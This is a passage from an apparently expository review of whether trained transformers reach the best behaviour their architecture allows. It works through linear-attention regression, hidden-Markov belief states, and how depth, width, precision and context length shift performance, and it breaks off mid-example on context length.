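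Neither prediction includes the claim that the networks are optimal, but an optimality account could start from the same measurement. A modeller could take the 15 million bits that the eight-megabyte transformer can store, work out the best way to divide them between memorising particular texts and learning general patterns, and compare the result with what the network does.

This approach works only if the usable limit is roughly the same on both tasks. The storage limit carried over fairly well from random sequences to web text. Usable depth seems less likely to carry over, since it changed when Curth and colleagues trained their models further. Usable context also seems less likely to, since it depends on what the network has to do with the text. If a modeller allows the limit to differ between tasks by an unknown factor, that factor is a new free parameter.

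The modeller should therefore choose the measuring task, the measure and any threshold before looking at the behaviour to be explained. If the prediction then fails, the network may not be optimal, or the limit measured on one task may not apply to the other. Measuring the limit on a third task would help to decide which. If the result matches the limit from the first task, the modeller has less reason to blame the measurement and more reason to give up the claim of optimality.

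## Deriving behaviour from architecture with nothing left to fit

If a network is simple enough for researchers to find its best weights by algebra, they do not need to measure a usable limit. They can derive the network's behaviour from the architecture, the task and the training objective, with no constant left to adjust. Several groups have done this for a single layer of attention that performs regression, and one group has done part of it for a small transformer that predicts the output of a hidden process.

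### One layer of linear attention

The task is the regression problem described earlier, in which the network sees *n* examples and must predict *y* for a new *x*. Each *x* is a list of *d* numbers, and *y* is their weighted sum, with the prompt's hidden coefficients as the weights. The simplest version has no noise, and all inputs and coefficients come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

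The network is one attention head with no feed-forward block. Each example enters as a single token holding both *x* and *y*, and the new input enters as the last token, with a zero in place of *y*. The head uses *linear attention*, which takes the raw scores as weights, so a weight can be negative. An ordinary head uses a function called softmax to turn its scores into positive weights.

As von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), such a head can make its prediction in three steps:

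1. Multiply each number in an example's input by the matching number in the new input, and add up the products to get a score.
2. Multiply the score by the example's *y*.
3. Add up the results for all the examples and multiply the total by a constant, $\eta$.

$$\hat{y} = \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,(x_i \cdot x)$$

In the earlier problem with one input, the examples were (1, 2) and (2, 3) and the new *x* was 3. The scores are 3 and 6, so the total is 3 × 2 + 6 × 3 = 24, and the head predicts 24$\eta$.

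This is the same as one step of gradient descent, the method engineers use to train networks. Suppose we fit a line to the examples, starting with every coefficient at zero. The line predicts zero everywhere, so its error on each example is $y_i$. Gradient descent reduces the squared error by moving the coefficients in the direction of $\sum y_i x_i$, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The updated line makes exactly the same prediction as the head. The head computes this step from the examples in the prompt, without changing its own weights.

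### Why one step is the best possible

In the noisy version of that problem, a Bayesian reasoner multiplied 3 by 8/6, where 6 is the sum of the squared inputs plus 1, and answered 4.0. To do the same, the head would have to divide by a number that depends on the examples, but it can only multiply and add. With several inputs, it would have to invert a matrix. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) proves that the training loss equals a constant plus the average squared distance between the head's coefficients and the Bayesian ones. The best head is therefore the one whose sums of products come closest to the Bayesian answer.

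Using products of the examples' inputs with one another, or the squares of their outputs, would not help the head. If we reverse the sign of every coefficient, the right answer changes sign but these quantities stay the same, so they don't determine which of the two answers is right. All the inputs have the same distribution, so there is no reason to treat them differently, and only $\eta$ is left to choose. More heads of this kind would not reduce the error, because they would only add up the same products.

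Averaged over all prompts, the squared error is

$$\text{error}(\eta) = d\left[1 - 2\eta n + \eta^2\, n\,(n + d + 1)\right]$$

If the examples' inputs were perfectly balanced, *n* would replace the last bracket, and a multiplier of 1/*n* would give no error at all. Random inputs are never perfectly balanced, and the extra *d* + 1 accounts for that. The error is lowest when

$$\eta = \frac{1}{n+d+1}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \text{error} = \frac{d(d+1)}{n+d+1}$$

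With 10 inputs and 20 examples, the multiplier is 1/31 and the expected squared error is 3.55, compared with 10 for always guessing zero. A reasoner without the head's limits makes no error, because ten noiseless examples are enough to solve for ten coefficients.

Noise in the outputs adds its variance to the denominator of $\eta$. In the small problem, with one input, two examples and a noise variance of 1, the best multiplier is 1/5. The table compares the best head with the Bayesian reasoner on the original examples and on the same examples with every number halved.

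| Examples | New *x* | Best head | Bayesian reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), (2, 3) | 3 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| (0.5, 1), (1, 1.5) | 3 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

The known architecture gives both answers, 4.8 and 1.2, without any adjustment. No single bell-curve prior gives both, whatever its mean and variance. A psychologist who didn't know the architecture could still explain the 4.8 alone as Bayesian by assuming an extremely wide prior.

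### Whether training finds the best weights

Two other groups derived the same optimum at about the same time. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) also allows the inputs to have different variances. The best head then takes a smaller step for an input that varies more. With 20 examples and two inputs of variance 1 and 4, it averages the products over the examples and multiplies the average by 0.77 for the first input and 0.22 for the second.

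Mahankali and colleagues show that the result also holds for many nonlinear tasks. Even when a randomly chosen deep neural network produces the outputs, the best head takes one step of *linear* regression, because it cannot use more complicated patterns.

A network's *optimality gap* is its loss minus the lowest loss its architecture could reach on the same task. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) proves that training reduces this gap to zero for the linear head. The proof assumes an endless supply of new prompts, infinitely small training steps, and small starting weights of a special form. Ordinary training does not meet these conditions exactly, so we still need experiments to check whether a real network's gap reaches zero.

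Von Oswald and colleagues had already trained heads on prompts with ten inputs and ten examples, drawing the inputs uniformly from between −1 and 1. On 10,000 new problems, each trained head made nearly the same predictions as a head whose weights they had set by hand to perform one step of gradient descent. Once corrected for scale, the trained weights also matched the hand-set ones, and a head with the average of the two sets did equally well.

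Von Oswald and colleagues found the value of $\eta$ for the hand-set head by a numerical search. The search minimised the error on the regression problems and did not use the trained head's answers, so $\eta$ was not a free parameter. The search was not strictly necessary, because for inputs like these the same algebra gives a multiplier of 5/33, or about 0.15.

They also tested inputs from a wider range than the one used in training. The trained head and gradient descent quickly got worse together. The earlier example with 10 inputs and 20 examples shows why. Doubling the examples' inputs makes the head's estimated coefficients 2.6 times too large on average and raises the expected error from 3.55 to 61.6, even if the new input keeps its usual scale. Least squares would still make no error. The explanation that the head succeeds because it has learned regression would not predict this failure.

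### Training on 20 examples and testing on 40

The derivation also predicts what happens if the test prompts have a different length from the training prompts. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the layer divides its total by the number of examples in the prompt. When it has trained on *N* examples and we test it on *M*, their error formula becomes, for standard normal inputs and coefficients,

$$\text{error} = \frac{d(d+1)\left(N^2/M + d + 1\right)}{(N+d+1)^2}$$

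The table applies this to ten inputs.

| Examples in training | Examples in the test | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 3.55 |
| 20 | 40 | 2.40 |
| 40 | 40 | 2.16 |
| 20 | unlimited | 1.26 |

The network trained on 20 examples shrinks the average, multiplying it by 20/31, or 0.65, because an average over only 20 examples is unreliable. With 40 examples, a multiplier of 0.78 would be better, but the network's weights no longer change, so its estimates stay too small. Even with an unlimited number of examples, an error of 1.26 would remain.

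Someone who knew only about the 40-example test would see the network fall 0.24 short of the optimum. A psychologist might explain such a shortfall as adaptation to an unmeasured environment outside the laboratory. Here the other environment is the training distribution, and its known prompt length predicts the size of the shortfall. The explanation would be wrong if a network trained on 20 examples had an error of 2.16 or 3.00 on the longer prompts.

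The prediction depends on details of the architecture that are easy to overlook, such as whether the layer divides the sum over the examples by their number. Without that division, a layer trained on prompts with 20 examples would have the same error of 3.55 on prompts of that length. On prompts with 40 examples, its error would rise to 5.42 instead of falling to 2.40, because the sum would be about twice as large and the multiplier would still be 1/31.

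The 2023 proofs came after the 2022 experiments, so nobody used them to predict that a trained head would take one step of gradient descent. This order matters less than it would in psychology, because the derivation contains nothing that anyone could have adjusted to fit a different result. If the trained heads had behaved differently, the algebra would still have given the same multiplier, and researchers would have had to conclude that training had not reached the optimum.

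However, they chose to leave out softmax and the feed-forward block because the mathematics is much easier without them, so a success here doesn't show that ordinary transformers are also near their optimum.

### Closer to ordinary attention

Later work extends these results towards ordinary attention and more realistic training. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) proves that a softmax layer trained on in-context regression behaves like a linear one if the prompts are long enough. One reason, given in *Multi-layer Cross-attention is Provably Optimal for Multi-modal In-context Learning* (2026), is that softmax gives more weight to examples whose inputs resemble the new one. When the inputs are normally distributed, this shifts their weighted average by an amount proportional to the new input, so the prediction is still a linear function of the new input.

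These results hold only for very long prompts, so they do not imply that a softmax head with 20 examples should have an error of 3.55. *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (2026) covers every context length. It shows that a sufficiently wide attention layer gets close to the best performance possible for one layer by giving past evidence equal weight. But this result holds only to leading order, so smaller terms could still change an exact figure.

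*Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) moves from predicting numbers to predicting one of two categories. It proves that a trained softmax layer performs one step of gradient descent with a normalised step size. However, the network was trained to reproduce the output of gradient descent, so the fact that it does something similar is weaker evidence than the regression result, where the training signal was only the right answer.

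The limits of linear attention matter more as it becomes more common in real models. *What can linear attention learn from nonlinear teachers in-context?* (2026) shows that a linear-attention block can extract only the linear part of a nonlinear task. For example, suppose *y* is the square of the usual weighted sum. Reversing the sign of an input *x* then leaves *y* unchanged, so the products of *x* and *y* cancel out on average, and the examples are effectively noise for the layer, however many the prompt contains.

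The 2023 proofs assumed that every training prompt has a new set of coefficients. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) drops this assumption and includes the number of different training tasks in the model, along with the context length and the number of inputs. An experimenter knows all three numbers before training, so including them makes the model more realistic without adding parameters to fit.

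### Predicting a hidden process

Language models predict tokens rather than regression outputs, and the tokens often depend on something that isn't stated in the text. A *hidden Markov model* is a simple source of such data. It moves at random among states that an observer can't see and emits a token at each step.

The process in the second case, Mess3, has three hidden states, A, B and C, with matching tokens a, b and c. At each step it moves to each of the other two states with probability *x* (which here no longer denotes an input), and otherwise stays in its current state. It then emits the token that matches its new state with probability $\alpha$, and otherwise emits one of the other two with equal probability. If *x* is 0.15 and $\alpha$ is 0.6, the process stays in the same state 70 per cent of the time and emits the matching token 60 per cent of the time.

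An ideal observer tracks a *belief state*, the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. Before any token, each state has a probability of one third. After one a, the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. Before using the next token, the observer allows for a possible move between hidden states, which changes the probabilities to 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26. If the next token is also an a, Bayes' rule raises the probability of A to 0.73. The observer repeats these two operations for each token, starting from the previous belief state.

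In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for belief states inside transformers trained on such data. A belief state for Mess3 is three probabilities that sum to one, so each sequence of tokens corresponds to a point in a triangle. Together the points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the network's 64-number vectors to the belief states, and the mapped vectors reproduced the fractal.

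When Shai and colleagues fitted the map to 20 per cent of the inputs, it also worked on the other 80 per cent. The fractal disappeared when they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, and all the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. These results suggest that the fractal is not just a product of the map's many adjustable numbers.

The belief states in this study are those of an observer with no limits on computation, so they are derived without reference to the architecture. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, asked how attention could produce them, given that it processes all the tokens in parallel. They trained one-layer transformers on Mess3 and looked at the vectors between the attention heads and the feed-forward block. These vectors also formed a fractal, but a different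 one from the ideal observer's.

### Why attention adds separate corrections

Under Bayes' rule, the effect of a token depends on the tokens before it. The first token a raised the probability of A by 0.27. The second raised it by 0.25, from 0.48 to 0.73, and later ones have less effect. But in the first layer, what a head copies from an earlier position depends only on the token there and its position, because no earlier layer has combined that token with the ones before it. The head can give positions different weights, but then it can only add up the results.

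Piotrowski and colleagues therefore replaced the step-by-step update with a sum of separate corrections. For Mess3 it has the form

$$\text{belief} = \pi + \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} (1-3x)^k\,(b_k - \pi)$$

Here *n* is the number of tokens so far, $\pi$ is the starting belief of one third for each state, and $b_k$ is the belief that the token *k* places back would have justified on its own when it appeared. The factor 1 − 3*x* comes from the hidden process. If the probability of A is above one third, one more step keeps 1 − 2*x* of the excess in A and brings in *x* of the matching shortfall from B and C, so the excess is multiplied by 1 − 3*x*, which is 0.55 when *x* is 0.15.

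The table shows the probability of state A under each method after a run of a's, with $\alpha$ at 0.6.

| Tokens seen | Bayes' rule | Sum of separate corrections |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| a, a | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| a, a, a | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| ten a's | 0.82 | 0.92 |

The sum overstates the probability because successive tokens are partly evidence of the same thing. If the process was in A a moment ago, it is probably still there, and both tokens reflect that. The sum counts this shared evidence twice. The feed-forward block then has to correct the result, and in the trained networks it turned the first fractal into one close to the ideal observer's.

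If attention computes this sum, the weight on a token should be multiplied by 0.55 with each step back, giving relative weights of 1, 0.55, 0.30 and 0.17. Piotrowski and colleagues found this decay in a network trained with *x* at 0.15 and $\alpha$ at 0.6. The weights depended very little on which tokens appeared. The vectors the head copied formed three clusters, one for each token, at the corners of a triangle, as the sum requires.

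Some of these predictions require measurements from the network. The sum fixes how the attention to a given token decays but not its initial size. In a ten-token sequence, nine measured weights, one for each token as seen from the next position, determine the other 36 weights on earlier tokens. The factor of 0.55 is a zero-parameter prediction, but the predicted lengths of the copied vectors depend partly on these nine measured weights.

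### When one head is not enough

The factor 1 − 3*x* is negative when *x* is greater than 1/3. When *x* is 0.5, its maximum, the process never stays in the same state for two steps. An *a* one step back is then evidence against state A now, while an *a* two steps back is weak evidence for it. The weights should be 1, −0.5, 0.25 and so on.

A single ordinary attention head cannot produce the alternating signs, because softmax makes every weight positive, but two heads together can. One attends to the current token and those an even number of steps back. The other attends to tokens an odd number of steps back and copies vectors that point in the opposite direction, so the signs alternate when the two outputs are added.

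Piotrowski and colleagues trained networks with different numbers of heads and compared their next-token probabilities with the best possible ones. When *x* was above 1/3, networks with one head did worse and represented the belief states incompletely. At *x* = 0.5, their version of the fractal was clearly wrong. Adding a second head fixed this, and the two heads had opposite vectors and the predicted pattern of attention. One layer with two heads was enough for good performance at every setting they tested.

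The one-head networks were not certain to fail. With decaying positive weights, different sequences can produce slightly different sums, and a large enough feed-forward block could in principle work out the sequence from the sum and calculate the right belief. The positive weights therefore put a hard limit on what the head can add up, but not on what the whole network can compute. This makes the networks' failure more informative, although it doesn't show whether better training could have found a way round the limit.

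### Where the derivation misses

The sum closely matched the vectors after attention when $\alpha$ was between 0.2 and 0.6. Outside that range, the mismatch grew gradually, and Piotrowski and colleagues leave its size and cause for later work. One plausible cause is that adding corrections works best when each one is small. Tokens carry no information when $\alpha$ is 1/3, and they carry more as $\alpha$ moves away from that value.

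*Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026) uses Mess3 with $\alpha$ at 0.85 and *x* at 0.05, well outside the range where the sum fits closely. Researchers could check whether the mismatch grows at those values, as this explanation implies.

The second misfit concerns the vectors that represent tokens before attention acts on them. The derivation predicts their direction and length. The vectors lay along the predicted line at every position, but at the first two positions they pointed the opposite way. Piotrowski and colleagues write that they do not understand why. The sequences have only ten positions, so the exception covers a fifth of them.

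The sum also fails for another process that Shai and colleagues studied, which emits two random binary digits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and repeats. A single earlier digit gives no information about the current hidden state, so every correction from an earlier token is zero, and the first layer should move no information between positions. But a network has to combine digits in some layer to track this process, and Shai and colleagues found accurate belief states in the vectors of all layers taken together. The published version of Piotrowski and colleagues' paper extends the analysis of Mess3 to several layers, but a process like this one needs corrections that depend on pairs of tokens.

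### Which predictions came first

Simplex (2025), the research organisation behind this work, describes a top-down derivation in which the researchers took the equations for belief updating, restricted them to what attention can do, and compared the result with trained networks. Simplex writes that the theory works well "though not perfectly".

The 2025 paper describes a less direct derivation. Piotrowski and colleagues observed that the attention weights were close to powers of 1 − 3*x* and, "encouraged by this correspondence", assumed that attention computes the sum of corrections. They then derived the detailed equations from that assumption. The abstract of an earlier workshop version, *Constrained Belief Updating and Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, also describes finding the process in the network before connecting it to the equations. The decay of 0.55 was therefore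 part of the evidence for the assumption, and it can't also count as a successful prediction.

They still had much less freedom than a modeller who chooses a prior, because the factor comes from the process that generated the data and the same formula has to work for every value of *x* without adjustment. But if the observed factor had been 0.45, they might have tried one of the other reasonable ways to restrict Bayes' rule.

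One alternative is to choose the weights that make a weighted sum of tokens as accurate an estimate as possible. Because neighbouring tokens share evidence, these weights fall faster. With *x* at 0.15 and $\alpha$ at 0.6, standard methods for combining noisy signals give a factor of about 0.47 over a long sequence, instead of 0.55. The feed-forward block can correct for double counting, so 0.55 may still be close to the best choice for the network as a whole. But Piotrowski and colleagues assume this, whereas the regression papers prove that their multiplier gives the lowest possible loss. The match at 0.55 therefore supports their description of what attention computes more than the claim that this computation is optimal under the network's limits.

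The prediction about heads depends much less on the assumption. When *x* is above 1/3, the best weighted sum also has alternating signs, so both ways of restricting Bayes' rule require a second head. The threshold of 1/3 comes from the process, and the need for positive weights comes from softmax, which was part of the design before training. Piotrowski and colleagues say they anticipated the need for a second head, although they did not publish the prediction before running the experiment. The prediction could easily have failed, since the one-head networks might have done as well above the threshold as below it. Its success is therefore stronger evidence than the close fit to the attention weights.

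## Changing depth, width, precision or context and checking the predicted shift

Piotrowski and colleagues added a second attention head to a one-layer network, changing one of its limits while keeping the task the same. This kind of experiment is a harder test of an optimality account than fitting it to a single network, because the account has to predict how the behaviour will change.

Suppose the account predicted that the one-toss machine would output 0.33 after heads, heads, heads, tails, but it outputs 0.40. A modeller can keep the account by assuming that training gave the machine a Beta(2, 2) prior instead of a uniform one. The engineer then trains three more machines that differ from the first only in how many tosses they take as input.

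| Tosses the input holds | Best answer, uniform prior | Best answer, Beta(2, 2) prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

The modeller fitted the prior to the first machine, so the account's answers for the other three are predictions. If all four machines output 0.40, the repaired account is wrong. Psychologists can rarely run this kind of test. They can distract people to make them remember less, but they can't reduce someone's memory capacity by exactly two items, or raise the same person again with a larger capacity.

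It is hard to change only one resource, since an extra layer also adds weights and may need longer training. But an extra layer, like a longer context window, can't make the best achievable loss worse, because the layer can leave its input unchanged.

Many experiments that vary a resource limit test only what the architecture can do. A constrained-optimality account also has to predict which mistakes the best three-layer network makes on a task, and a proof that no three-layer network can solve the task doesn't identify those mistakes. The two kinds of test agree only when the network can solve the task perfectly, because the best network then makes no mistakes.

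### Twelve layers and two thousand steps

The best single layer of linear attention takes one step of gradient descent, so a natural guess is that a twelve-layer network takes twelve steps. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compares this guess with the alternative that the network uses a faster procedure, Newton's method for inverting a matrix.

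Newton's method finds the reciprocal of a number *s* without dividing. It starts with a guess *m* and repeatedly replaces it with 2*m* − *sm*². Each step squares the error, which is the difference between *sm* and 1, whereas a gradient descent step multiplies it by a constant. An error of 0.5 shrinks to about 0.03 after four halvings and to about 0.000015 after four squarings.

Fu and colleagues trained a twelve-layer transformer with ordinary softmax attention on problems with 20 inputs and up to 40 examples. They then froze the network and fitted a new output stage to each layer to get a prediction at every depth. For each layer, they looked for the number of steps of Newton's method, and of gradient descent, that gave errors most similar to the layer's own. From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer matched about three more Newton steps than the layer before it. The matching number of gradient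 descent steps grew exponentially, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient descent steps.

The contrast was clearest on problems where the inputs varied a hundred times more in some directions than in others, with new directions for each prompt. The network did about as well as 21 steps of Newton's method, while gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to match it. If each layer takes one step, a twelve-layer network can't take 2,000, so its known depth rules out plain gradient descent. A psychologist who found the same performance in a person couldn't rule it out this way, because the person might be taking 2,000 very quick steps.

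This experiment tests which algorithm the network resembles, not whether it is optimal. Fu and colleagues chose the step count that best matched each layer, but they did not control how those counts grew from layer to layer. They also took most of their depths from the layers of one network instead of training a new network at each depth. The middle layers of a twelve-layer network need not hold the best answer that a six-layer network could give.

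Their proof shows how far they were from knowing the optimum. It constructs a transformer that runs *k* Newton steps in *k* + 8 layers, so twelve layers would give four steps, but the trained network matched 21. A smaller study, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026), has a similar gap. Its trained linear-attention network was about as accurate as four steps of gradient descent with a well-chosen step size, although, judging by a known construction, the network seems too small to run four steps.

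### A predicted error for each depth

Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, did derive an optimum for each depth. Their network is a stack of *L* linear-attention layers that all share the same weights. They prove that idealised training on the standard regression task leaves only one quantity to settle, the size *g* of the gradient step that every layer takes. Training ends at the value that gives the lowest error:

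$$\text{error}(L) = \min_g \; \text{average of } (1 - g\lambda)^{2L}$$

Here $\lambda$ measures how much a prompt's examples vary along a given direction. Each layer multiplies the remaining error in that direction by 1 − *g*$\lambda$, and no single *g* is best for every direction. The table shows the formula's results for large problems, on a scale where always guessing zero scores 1.

| Layers | As many examples as inputs | Four times as many examples as inputs |
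|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.072 |
| 3 | 0.3125 | 0.031 |

Bordelon and colleagues trained networks with 32 inputs at several depths and prompt lengths, and the final losses closely followed the formula. This tests optimality without fitting anything to the networks' behaviour. A loss that stayed at 0.50 when a second layer was added, or fell to 0.20, would have refuted the prediction.

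The derivation also predicts when extra layers should not help. Suppose two inputs have variances 1 and 4 and examples are unlimited. If the same input always varies more, one layer can take a step of 1 for the first input and 1/4 for the second and make no error. If the two variances swap at random between prompts, the layer has to use the same step for both. The lowest error is then 0.55 with one layer and 0.24 with two, compared with 5 for always guessing zero. In the experiments, deeper networks did better when the directions of high variance changed from prompt to prompt, but not when the variances were fixed, even after long training.

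With as many examples as inputs, two layers that share weights can reach an error of 0.375 at best. Layers with separate weights could take different steps, and the best steps, 1 and 1/3, would lower the error to 0.333. But Bordelon and colleagues show that layers with separate weights stay equal throughout idealised training if they start equal, so training would still stop at 0.375.

Bordelon and colleagues also found that depth helped networks with ordinary softmax attention, but they had no exact error to compare with. Another way to allow more steps is to let the network write down intermediate results. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) proves that some setting of a one-layer network's weights then performs several steps of gradient descent, but not that this is the best the layer can do.

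### Thresholds in depth

Other researchers have studied tasks that a network can solve perfectly if it has enough layers. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) uses chains of lookups. Each lookup finds the previous occurrence of the current letter and moves to the letter after it. In the sequence b a e b c a b e b d e a, the last a leads back to the earlier a and then to the b after it. A second lookup, starting from that b, leads to c.

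As in the chain-of-command task, a network can double the distance it covers with each layer, so the required depth grows with the logarithm of the number of lookups. Sanford and colleagues prove that a network needs at most $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers for *k* lookups. Four layers are enough for seven lookups, and five layers are enough for fifteen.

They trained networks with two to six layers on chains of up to sixteen lookups, and each extra layer roughly doubled the longest chain a network could follow. They report that four-layer networks performed well on up to four lookups, five-layer networks on up to eight and six-layer networks on up to sixteen. In a closer analysis, they place the threshold where the formula predicts. The attention patterns also resembled the intermediate lookups in their proof.

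This tests what the architecture can do. The proof that shallower networks must fail relies on an unproved conjecture and gives only the rate at which the required depth grows. It doesn't imply that a four-layer network must fail at exactly eight lookups, or specify what answers such a network should give when it fails.

*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) proves an exact limit for a simplified transformer. With *L* layers, it can reliably tell whether two points in a graph are connected only if they are at most 3<sup>*L*</sup> links apart, which is 9 links for two layers and 27 for three. Trained networks of both depths were more than 99 per cent accurate below the limit and unreliable above it, and a standard two-layer transformer had the same limit. Some proved bounds are much less useful as predictions. The construction in *A Little Depth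 Goes a Long Way* guarantees that there is a 48-layer transformer that can solve the problem on graphs with up to 16,384 points, but guarantees nothing for three layers.

*Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang, 2025) predicts where each added layer should make a difference. Its task, $L_k$, uses strings with *k* alternating blocks of a's and b's, such as aaabba for $L_3$. At each position, the network must output whether the last block has begun.

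For $L_3$, the transformer needs to check that the current letter is an a and that a b came earlier. For $L_4$, it needs to check that the current letter is a b and that an earlier a itself had a b before it. Each extra block adds another nested check, and each layer can perform one of these checks. Yang and colleagues prove, without relying on any unproved conjecture, that a transformer with *k* layers and no information about position can solve $L_{k+2}$ but not $L_{k+3}$.

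The networks were trained on strings of 201 to 250 letters and tested on strings of up to 400. A string counted as correct only if the network was right at every position.

| Layers | Accuracy on the hardest task it should solve | Accuracy on the next task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 22% |
| 2 | 100% | 51% |
| 3 | 100% | 37% |
| 4 | 100% | 49% |
| 5 | 100% | 75% |
| 6 | 95% | 66% |
| 7 | 95% | 77% |
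| 8 | 96% | 31% |
| 9 | 96% | 27% |

The threshold appears in nearly the right place at every depth. This again mainly tests what the architecture can do. Where a perfect solution exists, the table also shows whether training found it, which it did for networks of up to five layers. The ten-layer network reached only 62 per cent accuracy on $L_{12}$, well short of its optimum.

Nobody knows how well the best network would do on tasks beyond the threshold. The proof concerns strings of any length, so a five-layer network might still get every string of up to 400 letters right on $L_8$. The 75 per cent could therefore be near the optimum or far below it. Accuracy on $L_{11}$ fell from 46 per cent with seven layers to 31 per cent with eight. The eight-layer network was not the best possible for this test, because it could have computed the same function as the seven-layer one.

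### Which features fit into a narrow vector

Width limits how many features a network can store without overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage and colleagues, studies the choice between dropping features and overlapping them. In the paper, a small network is trained to compress a list of features into a shorter vector and then reconstruct the list, with any negative outputs set to zero.

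A network that has to store two features in a single number has three natural options. It can store only the first feature, only the second, or the first minus the second. Subtracting works perfectly when only one feature is present, because the sign shows which one it is. When both are present, they partly cancel.

To see which arrangement is best, suppose each feature is present with probability *p* and, when present, takes a random value between 0 and 1. Let errors on the second feature count half as much as errors on the first. If the network adds no constant to its outputs, the expected errors are as follows.

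| Arrangement | Expected error | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store only the first feature | *p*/6 | 0.017 | 0.150 |
| Store only the second feature | *p*/3 | 0.033 | 0.300 |
| Overlap both | *p*²/4 | 0.003 | 0.203 |

The network should overlap the features when *p* is below two thirds and drop the second one when *p* is above that. Elhage and colleagues calculated such losses across many combinations of frequency and importance, and mapped which arrangement was best. They then trained ten networks for each combination, discarded the worst, and averaged the results of the rest. The trained networks showed the same three outcomes, with similarly sharp boundaries between them.

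This tests optimality because the prediction is calculated from the losses before anyone looks at a trained network. But the calculation covers only three arrangements, and discarding the worst run hides some training failures. The comparison also varies the data rather than the width. The network could store both features without error if it had two numbers to store them in.

Later studies do vary the width. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) keeps 1,000 features and varies the vector's length from 10 to 100. It also varies weight decay, a training setting that normally penalises large weights. A modeller would have to include that penalty in the objective, because it can change which arrangement is best. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) counts how many features a network represents at the lowest loss. It distinguishes three cases: the network gives each feature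 its own direction, represents some features with overlap and drops others, or represents all features with overlap.

Fu and colleagues also tested width in regression. They found that twelve-layer networks with vectors of 32 or 64 numbers could imitate least squares on problems with 20 inputs, while narrower ones failed. This shows roughly how much width the task needs, but not what the best narrower network would do.

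Training doesn't always go straight to the best arrangement of features. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen et al., 2023) studied networks that store features in two dimensions, where the arrangements can be drawn as polygons. Regular polygons are critical points of the loss, where the slope is zero and training can linger. With six features, training moved through a series of four-sided arrangements, from simpler ones with a higher loss to more complex ones with a lower loss.

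If a network stops partway through this series, its arrangement will differ from the one calculated to have the lowest loss. Testing the prediction therefore requires checking the loss as well as the arrangement.

### Precision

A network that stores numbers in steps of 1/16 can't spread its attention evenly over 40 tokens, because each token's weight would be 0.025, which rounds to zero. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* describes how transformers with any fixed number of bits cannot attend evenly to ever longer inputs. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem in their proof by leaving the sums inside attention unrounded.

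*Complexity-theoretic tradeoffs between precision and expressivity in transformers* (2026) gives the sharpest result on precision. It proves that, when two *m*-bit strings are presented in a particular way, a one-layer, one-head transformer needs at least *m*/2 bits of precision, rounded up, to decide whether they are equal, and that this many is enough. Comparing two 16-bit strings this way therefore takes 8 bits of precision.

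*How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (Feng and colleagues, 2024) shows that the network size needed to solve arithmetic tasks falls sharply as precision rises. It also cites studies in which language models became clearly worse at mathematics when engineers reduced the precision of the models' numbers to 4 bits.

These studies all concern what a network can do at a given precision. None derives the best behaviour of a network whose precision is too low, such as which sums it should get wrong and by how much.

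The one-layer regression head shows what such a derivation could look like. With 10 inputs and 20 examples, its best multiplier is 1/31 and its error is 3.55. If the hardware can store the multiplier only in steps of 1/32, the best choice is 1/32, and the error rises by less than 0.01. With steps of 1/16, the best choice is 1/16, but the error rises to 9.22, close to the 10 that results from always guessing zero. An explanation based on precision would have to predict that as the steps get coarser, the error barely changes at first and then rises sharply. A real head's multiplier is the product of several stored weights, so the calculation for a trained network would be more complicated.

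### Context length

Context is easier to work with because a standard formula gives the best possible prediction from a limited window. *Effective Context in Transformers* (Fesharaki, Rami and Tchamkerten, 2026) uses sources in which the next symbol depends only on the previous *k* symbols. The lowest possible loss with a window of *w* symbols is the uncertainty that remains about the next symbol once those *w* are known. This loss never rises as the window grows, and it stops falling once *w* reaches *k*.

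Transformers trained on a sequence of binary digits, in which each digit depended on the previous twelve, needed a context window of twelve digits to reach the lowest possible loss. This tests optimality because a formula gives both that loss and the window at which the network should reach it.

Fesharaki and colleagues also found that a context window of the same nominal length can be less useful for prediction if each symbol is split into smaller parts. Suppose a machine predicts fair coin tosses, reading each toss as one symbol. Its lowest possible loss is 1 bit per toss. Now suppose each toss is written as two digits, 11 for heads and 00 for tails, and the machine sees the last two digits.

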